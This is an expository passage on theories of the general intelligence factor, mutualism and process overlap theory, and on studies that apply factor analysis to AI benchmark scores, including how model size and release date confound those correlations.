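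Across many children, suppose the two limits are independent and equally variable. The shared denominator doesn't affect the correlation. Each numerator has a variance proportional to 1 + m², and the two numerators have a covariance proportional to 2m, since each limit appears once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of m. Therefore:

r = 2m / (1 + m²)

For m = 0.2, the correlation is 0.4 / 1.04, or about 0.38. Two abilities that were uncorrelated at the start end up about as correlated as mental tests typically are.

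Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits, and a coupling of 0.05 between every pair. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, so the first component would explain about 54% of the variance, and a single factor fitted the data well. Raising the coupling to 0.08 within groups of four abilities and lowering it to 0.02 between groups produced four group factors beneath a general one. The correlations all stayed positive even when about a fifth of the couplings were negative.

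A coupling of only 0.05 has a large total effect because fifteen other abilities strengthen each one. In the simulation, an ability that would reach 3 on its own reaches 12 on average, so three-quarters of its final level comes from the other abilities. Mutualism can explain correlations of the usual size only if abilities strengthen one another a great deal.

### What mutualism predicts

If van der Maas and colleagues are right, the general factor should be weak in infancy and become stronger as abilities interact. They cite a 2005 study of infants aged 7 and 12 months, whose test scores correlated with one another much less than those of older children. They also cite Bayley, who found in 1949 that scores in the first three years of life barely correlated with scores at 18. In their model, the final level of an ability doesn't depend on where it started or how fast it grew, so a child who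 is ahead at two may not stay ahead.

These findings fit mutualism, but they are weak evidence for it. Tests for babies differ greatly from tests for schoolchildren, and low correlations might only mean that babies are hard to test. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated a single source of ability instead, early scores again predicted adult scores poorly and later scores predicted them better.

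In the simulation with a single source, the general factor only grew stronger over time, while in the simulation with mutualism it grew stronger and then weakened. The evidence on real children is mixed. One review of more than fifty studies found support for almost every pattern, and Carroll found the same number of factors at nearly every age in twelve data sets. A slightly stronger coupling also makes the later weakening disappear in the mutualism simulation, so neither the presence nor the absence of weakening in children would refute mutualism.

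Mutualism has a more distinctive implication for training. Raising the girl's limit for memory by 1 raised her reasoning by about 0.21, roughly a fifth of her memory's gain. If practice lifted her memory for a while without changing any limit or coupling, both abilities would return to their former levels. An ability can have a high loading because it helps many others or because many others help it, and the benefits of training it would spread widely only in the first case. The Indian market children's skill at selling was of little use to them in school arithmetic, which suggests that even closely related skills can be very weakly coupled.

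Mutualism can also explain some of the genetic evidence. A gene that raises only the limit for memory will also slightly improve reasoning, so twin studies would find that the two abilities share genetic influences. But Jensen had pointed out that the tests with the highest loadings are also the most heritable, and the basic model doesn't reproduce this pattern. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce it only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. They acknowledge that correlated limits undermine the idea of the model, and a defender of a general capacity could reply that these correlations amount to a small general capacity.

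The model explains the effects of brain injuries better than Thomson's does. Two abilities that helped each other in childhood can depend on separate tissue in an adult, so an injury may destroy one and leave the other intact. Under Thomson's model, the correlations would also vanish if psychologists could measure the bonds one at a time, whereas abilities that developed together would remain correlated however precisely psychologists measured them.

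Statistics alone can distinguish only some versions of mutualism from a general factor. If every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model predicts the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. If the helpful relations form a circle, no factor model is equivalent to the mutualism model. Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to refute their theory is to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. Nobody had found one when they wrote, but a defender of g can answer that the right property of the brain may be hard to measure.

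### Process overlap

A test-taker might have to choose the next number in the series 2, 4, 8 from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16, which isn't among the choices, so they have to drop the idea of doubling and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy, but suppressing the obvious answer is hard, and a problem about words or shapes may also require people to do that.

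In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) propose that different tests correlate because many kinds of test draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, which are mental operations such as keeping a goal in mind, switching between tasks and suppressing a tempting response. Tests also draw on more specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. As Burgoyne (2022) explains, the shared executive processes make all tests correlate, and the specific ones make similar tests correlate more strongly.

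Thomson added up the contributions of his bonds, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this among the processes within one domain, such as the verbal processes, but not between domains. For a verbal problem:

chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the executive demands × chance of meeting the verbal demands

The executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. Suppose a woman meets the verbal demands of one test 90% of the time and the spatial demands of another 50% of the time. If she always meets the executive demands, she solves 90% of the verbal problems and 50% of the spatial ones. If she meets them only 30% of the time, she solves 27% and 15%. The gap between her scores shrinks from 40 percentage points to 12, although her verbal and spatial abilities are the same as before.

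This can make g weaker in a group with higher executive ability, even if that ability varies just as much as in other groups. Suppose that in two groups, each person has a chance of either 0.5 or 0.9 of meeting the verbal demands, and likewise for the spatial demands. Both values are equally common, and the verbal, spatial and executive chances are independent of one another. In the weaker group, half the people have an executive chance of 0.3 and half of 0.7. In the stronger group, the two values are 0.6 and 1.0. On long tests, verbal and spatial scores will correlate at 0.63 in the weaker group and 0.42 in the stronger one. If the abilities' contributions were added together instead, the correlation would be 0.5 in both groups.

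Kovacs and Conway therefore predict that tests correlate more weakly among high scorers, a pattern that Spearman noticed and that a single capacity with fixed loadings does not predict. They add that the general factor explains less variance in nations with higher average scores, and that correlations between tests have fallen as scores have risen over the generations. But van der Maas and colleagues reviewed the research on individuals and judged that studies had not consistently replicated the effect.

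### What supports the bottleneck

There is better evidence that executive processes matter. In one kind of memory test, people read sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each, so they have to hold information in mind while doing something else. Two reviews estimated the correlation between tests of this general kind and fluid reasoning at 0.72 and 0.85. Tests that only require people to repeat a list usually correlate less strongly with reasoning.

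John Duncan and colleagues asked people to watch two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters from one side. Towards the end, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch from then on. Some people ignored the sign, although they could still repeat the instruction afterwards. Almost no one who scored above average on a test of fluid reasoning did this, but nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average did. When the experimenters pointed out errors after each trial, the people who had ignored the sign performed normally. This is good evidence that some low scorers fail because they lose track of the goal, even though they understand the task.

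Reaction times show a similar pattern. A person's slowest responses are more closely related to g than their fastest, and in one study the correlation was almost twice as large. Lapses of attention would explain this, because they lengthen some responses but not others. One might expect general slowness to affect the fast responses too.

If a bottleneck limits performance, training a specific ability should help most when the executive processes are already good. If a person's chance of meeting a test item's spatial demands rises from 0.5 to 0.9, their chance of solving it rises by 40 percentage points when they are certain to meet its executive demands, but by only 12 when their chance of meeting those is 0.3. Better executive processes should improve scores on many kinds of test at once. The rise in IQ over the generations offers a rough comparison. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up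 to 15 points per generation on tests like Raven's matrices, but only 2 or 3 points over half a century in vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A rise in one capacity behind all the tests should have raised vocabulary much more. Defenders of g reply that these gains were not gains in g. That reply is consistent, but it means that test scores can improve greatly without a rise in g.

Kovacs and Conway also cite double dissociations between verbal and spatial ability. These count against a single mechanism behind all cognitive abilities, but many defenders of g don't believe in one. Jensen denied that g was a mental process. He thought it reflected something like the speed of the brain's operations, which could affect many separate mechanisms. Kovacs and Conway reply that one promising candidate for such a property, the condition of the brain's connecting fibres, explains only about 10% of the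 variance in g.

*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), a reply in the same journal, treats the theory as support for g. A set of executive processes that limits performance on nearly every test does sound much like a general capacity. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several such processes, that they vary at least partly independently, and that different tests use different selections of them. They point out that tasks meant to measure executive processes often correlate weakly with one another. But measurement error would also weaken those correlations. If better tests showed that people strong in one executive process were nearly always strong in the others, the theory would differ little from one that posits a general capacity.

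### Causes and summaries

In a conference paper, Kovacs and Conway report that scores simulated from their theory fit a model with a general factor (g) at the top, even though the simulation contains no unitary ability. They conclude that being able to extract g does not show that g affects performance. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities. Thomson similarly suggested in 1950 that a factor might be no more real than a cost-of-living index.

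A cause and an index behave differently when someone intervenes. Turning up the heating in a room raises the reading on every thermometer, while warming one thermometer in your hand raises only that reading and doesn't change the room's temperature. A price index is calculated from the prices of individual goods. If bread makes up 5% of the index and its price rises by 10%, the index rises by 0.5% as a result, but nobody can make bread more expensive by raising the index first.

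Prices can still rise together because they share causes. Bread and cake both need flour, and expensive fuel raises the cost of transporting almost everything. A government that prints too much money can push up nearly all prices at once. That would be a single common cause, though the index would only measure its effects. Similarly, a general capacity might exist even if an IQ score is calculated as a summary. To find out, researchers have to study what produces the scores.

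We can often use g to predict performance without knowing what causes it. Van der Maas and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, provided nobody takes g for a single process or capacity. A pupil's general score is a fair guide to how she will do on a test she hasn't taken, as long as she resembles the people whose scores produced the correlations. If a tutor then coaches her on one test in the battery, her total will rise, but we can no longer use the old correlations to predict whether she will do better on anything else.

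## Whether AI benchmark scores share a general factor

Factor analysis needs only a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and the test-takers don't have to be people. Since 2023, several research groups have applied it to AI systems' benchmark scores, looking for the pattern that Spearman found among schoolboys.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for example, consists of school word problems. In one of them, a family has 180 children, with five boys for every seven girls, and the boys share $3,900. The correct answer is $52 each. The systems in these studies are nearly all large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then usually train them further to follow instructions. (Developers call these programs "models", but "systems" avoids confusion with statistical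 models.)

### Systems in place of people

The people who take an IQ test are mostly unrelated, whereas many AI systems are derived from one another. Anyone can download an openly published system, train it a little more or merge it with another, and publish the result under a new name. Suppose a researcher collects 600 systems that are slight variants of three originals, 200 of each. Two unrelated benchmarks would then have about a one in seven chance of correlating above 0.9, because the sample effectively contains only three systems.

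There are also few truly distinct systems, and few of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compares pairs of benchmarks that may share as few as five systems. With five systems, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they can choose training data and methods to raise those scores. This could strengthen the correlations between benchmark scores if developers who work hard on one benchmark work hard on all of them, or weaken the correlations if developers concentrate on different ones.

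### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models from the GPT-3 period, since superseded, on 27 tasks from a public battery called HELM. The correlations between tasks were largely positive and averaged 0.56. A rule that weighs fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic.

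The same correlations also show a strong general dimension. If 27 tests correlate at 0.56 on average, the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variance. The three factors were also positively correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. A higher-order general factor could explain these correlations, as with Thurstone's primary abilities, but three correlations are too few to test this because one factor can usually reproduce three positive correlations exactly.

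The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and his colleagues attributed to the small sample. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found much the same three groups of tasks. Their results on instruction tuning (further training in following instructions) are more persuasive evidence for separate dimensions. Systems that had undergone it tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, the two abilities can't be a single dimension, because the tuning raised one and lowered the other.

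Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 systems listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They removed those with nearly identical scores, and then those with similar names and the same size, which left 591. The results hardly changed when they kept 2,415 systems instead. This is reassuring, although two systems with very different names can still be derived from the same model.

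The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, specialised knowledge and commonsense reasoning. All 66 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four group factors, but that model produced impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Because they adjusted this model to the data, other researchers would need to confirm it on different systems.

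Systems with more parameters, the values adjusted during training, tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, then rose slowly up to 80 billion. Ilić and Gignac suggest that a larger system needs proportionally more training text to benefit fully from its size.

The general factor seems about as strong in people as in AI systems once the comparison allows for measurement error and the range of abilities tested. The paper compares an average correlation between tests of 0.73 for AI systems with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Its AI tests covered a narrow range of abilities, with no spatial tests, so the Wechsler verbal subtests, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, are a fairer comparison. The AI tests were also unusually reliable. Reliability is the share of a score's variance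 that is not measurement error, and its median was 0.97 for the AI tests, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for the Wechsler subtests. Spearman's correction divides the average correlation by the reliability. This gives 0.75 for the AI systems and, assuming a reliability of 0.775, 0.71 to 0.77 for people.

Ilić and Gignac considered accuracy and narrowness separately and found that neither fully explained the difference, although the two together might. But if the Wechsler manual's reliability of 0.88 is right, the corrected human figures are only 0.63 to 0.68, and the systems' abilities would still be somewhat more closely related than people's.

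### One factor in newer systems

More recent studies have found general factors at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 systems on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Danish, with one component explaining 75% of the variance across eight tests.

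A general factor also appears in tests of creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) compares 83 systems in six creative domains and finds a first factor with an eigenvalue of 4.89, which accounts for 81.5% of the variance. In random scores for the same number of systems and domains, the first eigenvalue exceeded 1.53 only 5% of the time. The factor persisted when the analysis left out one of the domains.

These results don't establish that the creativity factor and the factor in the ten standard benchmarks are the same. The factor from a narrow battery can differ from the general factor of broader ones, as it did for people with the Cattell Culture Fair Test. AI researchers could find out whether the two are the same by giving every system several batteries and correlating the general factors, as Johnson and her colleagues did with people.

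Haznitrama and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind. They gave ten systems released in 2025 adapted versions of Raven's matrices and two other neuropsychological tests. One is a test of spatial working memory, in which the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already known to be empty. The other is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker works out the rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning.

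The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. With only ten systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the two scores could measure almost the same dimension or be only moderately related.

The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception. Its scores hardly correlated with the benchmark average (0.09), but they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that six of the systems had taken. Haznitrama and colleagues think both tests measure an abstract visual reasoning ability that standard benchmarks often miss.

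Some systems may also have been unable to read the pictures. The systems generally did worse with pictures than with text, whereas people solved 81% of the matrices shown as pictures and about 44% of those shown as text. In one condition of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information. Jensen would not have counted a performance as a mental ability if differences in eyesight explained much of the variation in it. By that standard, the picture matrices may not test reasoning in these systems. The ten systems, like Wissler's students, were also a selected group, which may have lowered the correlation.

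### Six rival structures

A total score does not show which questions a system got right, so *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 88 million individual answers from more than 4,000 systems on a public leaderboard. The six benchmarks covered broad knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult mathematics, following instructions, a mixture of hard reasoning tasks, and reasoning that combines many pieces of information without strict logic.

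Hardy and colleagues fitted each of six possible structures to many random samples of questions. They measured how badly each structure reproduced the correlations between answers, and how well it predicted whether held-back answers were correct. The second measure is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

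| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit to correlations | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | One dimension explains everything the questions share | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general factor acts through an ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities are distinct but related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
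| Bifactor | A general factor and six independent benchmark factors act directly | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The correlated bifactor structure reproduced the correlations best but was much worse at predicting new answers. It was probably flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor structure, which did well on both measures.

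Their preference is reasonable, but the predictions alone don't show that there is a general factor. Independent factors predicted the held-back answers just as well, presumably because a system's other answers on the same benchmark already predict them very well. The case for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which independent factors can't explain. The choice between the bifactor structure and the hierarchy is much less certain because, as with human test scores, the bifactor model has more freedom and can be expected to fit a little better.

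None of the six structures fits well by the usual standards. On one common index, where 0.95 counts as good, the bifactor structure scored 0.80 and the correlated bifactor 0.86, although researchers developed these standards on far smaller data sets. Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and found that the flexible structures could still fit well. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to what its questions share beyond the general factor. Some pairs of questions stayed correlated under every structure, perhaps because they required the same answer format.

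The analysis also provides fairly good evidence that the instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks each measure a dimension besides the general factor. After the bifactor model removed that factor, what remained had a reliability of 0.68 for instruction following and 0.62 for mathematics. Reliability was below 0.30 for the other four benchmarks, so there is little evidence that they do the same.

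A leaderboard average also ranks the top systems, which matter most to developers, differently from the general factor. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 40 systems in the top 1% of the leaderboard was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

### Why the number of factors differs

The largest number of factors, eight, comes from Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They gave 60 systems 44 tasks and named each factor after the tasks that loaded most strongly on it. The factors include everyday language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The main studies compare as follows:

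| Study | Systems | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | A general factor and one group factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser criterion and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
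| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | A general factor and six benchmark factors |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser criterion, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 and tends to keep too many. If 44 tasks were unrelated, the scores of 60 systems would still produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1 by chance. Strongly correlated tasks produce fewer by chance, but some of the eight factors still look weak. No task loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task.

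Maimon and colleagues checked how stable their factors were. All eight reappeared when they left out a random 30% of the systems, though each smaller sample would also have kept many of the full sample's chance patterns. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

Parallel analysis can err in the other direction, since it tends to keep too few factors when a general factor is strong. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model didn't fit. Haznitrama and colleagues, who report a single factor, may therefore have missed smaller ones.

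Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, as Thurstone did in 1938. This requirement spreads the variance of any general factor across the eight, so their result is compatible with a strong general factor.

The choice of benchmarks limits which factors can appear. If a battery has one benchmark each for mathematics, programming and medical knowledge, a separate mathematical ability would affect only the mathematics score, and the analysis would count it as specific to that test. With four mathematics benchmarks, the same ability would appear as a group factor. A battery of 44 tasks can therefore reveal more abilities than a battery of ten, even when both test the same systems.

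Analysing individual questions instead of benchmark totals can also reveal more factors. An analyst who has only one total for each benchmark can't separate an ability peculiar to that benchmark from random error. Answers to hundreds of questions make the ability detectable, because it causes those answers to correlate. A study of totals could therefore find one factor where Hardy and colleagues found seven, without contradicting their findings about the systems.

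The choice of systems affects how strong the general factor appears. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a long period with few shared systems, because systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that ten benchmarks each have a variance of 1 among systems of the same year, with 0.3 from the general factor and 0.7 from other influences, so that they correlate at 0.3. If a researcher adds older and newer systems until the general factor varies twice as widely, its variance quadruples to 1.2 and each benchmark's total variance rises to 1.9. The correlations then rise to 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63, and the first component's share of the variance rises from 37% to 67%, although no system has become more general. Psychologists get the same effect when they combine children of different ages in one sample.

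These choices change how strong the positive correlations are, but they have not made them disappear. It is well established that scores on text-based benchmarks correlate strongly across large groups of language models. How many further factors exist is less well established. Burnell and colleagues, Maimon and colleagues, and Hardy and colleagues all report factors for mathematics or reasoning, but they draw the boundaries differently. AI researchers have only a few analyses, of systems that soon go out of date, whereas Carroll had hundreds of data sets on people.

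### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Achievement is what a test-taker has already learned, such as French vocabulary, while they use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to deal with new problems. The distinction resembles that between crystallised and fluid ability. They call their factor "artificial general ability" because they think the question is open.

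The researchers give several reasons for suspecting that the scores reflect achievement rather than intelligence. An intelligence test should contain new problems, but language models learn from so much text that few kinds of question are likely to be new to them. Systems often fail to carry over a skill from one setting to another, and they make mistakes that people of low ability would easily avoid. The test battery also measured learning better than reasoning. Two of its three tests of fluid reasoning were mathematical, and the only group factor the researchers found was for knowledge and reading.

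On the other side, Ilić and Gignac cite a challenge that Detterman set after Watson, a computer IBM built for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, won it in 2011. Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the easier level, programmers could supply data and methods to suit the tests, while at the harder level the computer would have to organise the information itself. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may partly meet the harder standard, since developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks.

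This is a weak argument for intelligence. A system that has never seen a particular algebra problem may have learned from thousands of similar ones, and a pupil who prepared that way would be showing mostly achievement. Developers may also break the rule, knowingly or not.

The strength of the general factor can't settle the question. Spearman's examination rankings measured achievement, and they also had a strong general factor. The boys in his study attended the same school, so differences in their results might reflect how easily they learned. AI systems, however, don't share the same training. One may have trained on far more text than another, or on text that developers chose more carefully. Hebb's objection to comparing people's innate potential applies here as well.

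Some evidence suggests that these differences in training matter. Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor who submitted a system accounted for about 9% of the variation in benchmark scores, while the system's architecture, or basic design, accounted for about 4%. They treat the contributor as a rough stand-in for training data and methods that they couldn't observe.

AI researchers could train several systems of different designs on exactly the same text, a degree of control that psychologists don't have over their subjects' education. Differences in the systems' scores could then not come from differences in training data. A high-scoring system would have learned more from the same material, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

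Researchers could also test how systems learn something new. They might invent a small language, give each system the same twenty examples and measure how well it translates new sentences. The general factor should predict these results well if it reflects a capacity to learn or reason, but poorly if it is mostly stored knowledge, especially among systems that have similar amounts of knowledge.

The tests by Haznitrama and colleagues are a limited step in this direction. A computer program generated the text version of Raven's matrices, so the systems are unlikely to have seen those exact puzzles in training. The card-sorting test required them to discover a hidden rule from feedback. The correlation of 0.86 with standard benchmarks suggests that the general factor involves more than remembered answers. But Raven's matrices and card sorting are famous, and a system could have learned how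 they work from the many books and articles that describe them.

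## Why AI benchmark scores rise together

Newer AI systems are mostly larger than older ones, and developers train them on more text and try to improve each one at many things at once. Any of these factors could make benchmark scores correlate across systems, whether or not a general capacity underlies the scores.

### Five possible causes

Giving a system more parameters or using more computation to train it usually makes it better at predicting text. Since the text covers chemistry, law and programming, scores in all these subjects should rise together.

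The release date matters because training methods, computer chips and data all improve over time, so newer systems tend to do better on everything.

Differences in training text can explain why some AI systems score higher than others. A developer who removes more of the junk from web pages will probably end up with better material on both chemistry and law, which could raise its system's scores in both subjects. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which might make their scores correlate, but text that every system has learned from can't explain why their scores differ.

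*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how developers can also target many benchmarks at once. The researchers sampled ten million documents, less than 0.1% of the available text, and scored them by their resemblance to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. They then trained a classifier to estimate this score for the rest of the text, so that a developer could keep the best-matching documents. Training on those documents would tend to raise scores on all the targeted benchmarks together, even if the extra chemistry documents didn't improve the model's law scores.

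The last candidate is a general capacity. The five causes make different predictions:

| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Size and compute | Correlations shrink among systems of equal size and compute |
| Release date | Correlations shrink among systems released together |
| Training data | Correlations shrink among systems trained on the same text |
| Developers' efforts | Correlations shrink on benchmarks the developers didn't know about |
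| General capacity | Anything that raises the capacity also raises scores in areas where the system had no extra training |

More than one of these causes can operate at once. Extra compute might raise scores by building a general capacity. If so, an analyst who controls for compute also removes part of that capacity's effect on the scores. Psychologists would have the same problem if they controlled for age when comparing children's scores, because older children are better at reasoning.

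### How a trend makes a factor

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across AI systems just because both scores follow the release date. If each score is the sum of a shared date trend, with a variance of 3 across all systems, and a part unrelated to the date or the other benchmark, with a variance of 1, then each benchmark has a total variance of 4. The two have a covariance of 3, so their correlation is 3/4 = 0.75. With five such benchmarks, the first principal component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5 = 80% of the variance, more than it does in a typical battery of human cognitive tests. Yet among systems released on the same day, the correlation would be 0 because the trend doesn't vary.

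Real data are seldom so clear, so it helps to know how much correlation a common cause leaves behind. If two benchmarks correlate at r and the cause explains a share s of the variance in each, then removing it subtracts s from the covariance and from both variances:

remaining correlation = (r − s) / (1 − s)

In the example, s is 0.75 and no correlation remains. If the benchmarks had correlated at 0.9, a correlation of 0.6 would remain, so the trend could not be the whole explanation.

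### Removing size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating true-or-false formulas and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. Two tasks about remembering items in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11. When Kearns extracted five factors, one accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

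He then fitted a curve for each task to predict a system's score from its number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After he subtracted these predictions from the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The formula above predicts roughly this fall if size explained 31% of the variance in a typical task. Size would have had to explain 64% to produce the whole correlation of 0.64, and it didn't explain that much in any of the 19 tasks.

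Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, because a small system trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Part of the remaining 0.48 may therefore come from differences in compute that parameter count doesn't measure.

Kearns himself went further, concluding that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size and that including size in the analysis shows the factor to be "illusory". He based this on what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each task has its own error. The relation between capabilities and scores is S-shaped, because a task that is too hard for small systems and easy for large ones distinguishes only among mid-sized ones.

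The model recovers three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance:

- The first covers counting, reading tables and parsing simple formulas, and systems begin to acquire it at small sizes.
- The second covers logical deduction, sarcasm and judgements about causes, and appears in larger systems.
- The third covers tasks with many steps, such as tracking the swapped objects, and is mostly found in the largest systems.

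The single large factor broke up because Kearns changed the shape of the curve, and accounting for size had almost nothing to do with it. When he fitted a version with the S-shaped relation and no term for size, its three main factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. His factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still sit above them, as one did above Thurstone's primary abilities. Kearns acknowledges that his model doesn't support causal conclusions.

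His own prediction test suggests that the tasks have more in common than their dependence on system size. He withheld one task at a time and predicted how the top fifth of systems would do on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for the structured model, which did better on all 19 tasks. The structured model also uses size, but ordinary principal components, which use only scores on the other 18 tasks, had an error of 1.47. So a system's other results predict its score on a new task much better than its parameter count does.

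### Removing the release date

Krakauer removed the effect of time instead. He collected scores for 39 systems released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the cells in his table are empty. Early systems have no scores on the newer benchmarks, and developers no longer report scores on the old ones. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 systems with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

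The first component explained 90% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.87. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time. This trend accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After the trend was removed, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance.

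This is fairly good evidence that steady progress over time isn't the only cause, although 19 systems is a very small sample. Some of the remaining 77% may still reflect the date, because progress doesn't follow a straight line. If scores on several benchmarks jumped in the same few months, a straight line would miss all of those jumps, and the scores would remain correlated for that reason alone.

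Systems released in the same month also differ in size, since developers often sell a cheap small version alongside an expensive large one. Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 systems and doesn't correct for size, while Kearns doesn't correct for release date. Each analysis may therefore still include much of the effect that the other removed, and the correlation after both corrections could be well below both 0.71 and 0.48.

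### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

The title of Krakauer's paper, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a comparison between periods. He grouped the systems by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Systems | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
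| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the fall to growing specialisation. In the second period, developers all trained bigger systems on more data, so every ability improved together. Later their methods diverged, and some built systems that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

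That is plausible, but four systems are too few to show it. If four systems took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points can't spread out evenly in every direction. In Krakauer's simulations of seven systems, the first component reaches 64% on unrelated benchmarks about one time in twenty. He says the result for the last period is only descriptive.

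He puts more weight on the earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, or to 77% when he includes GPQA Diamond. He calls this real divergence because systems released within six months of each other hardly differ in date. But each group contains only seven or eight systems. A correlation of 0.90 among eight systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven has an interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging several correlations reduces this uncertainty slightly, but not enough to establish a difference.

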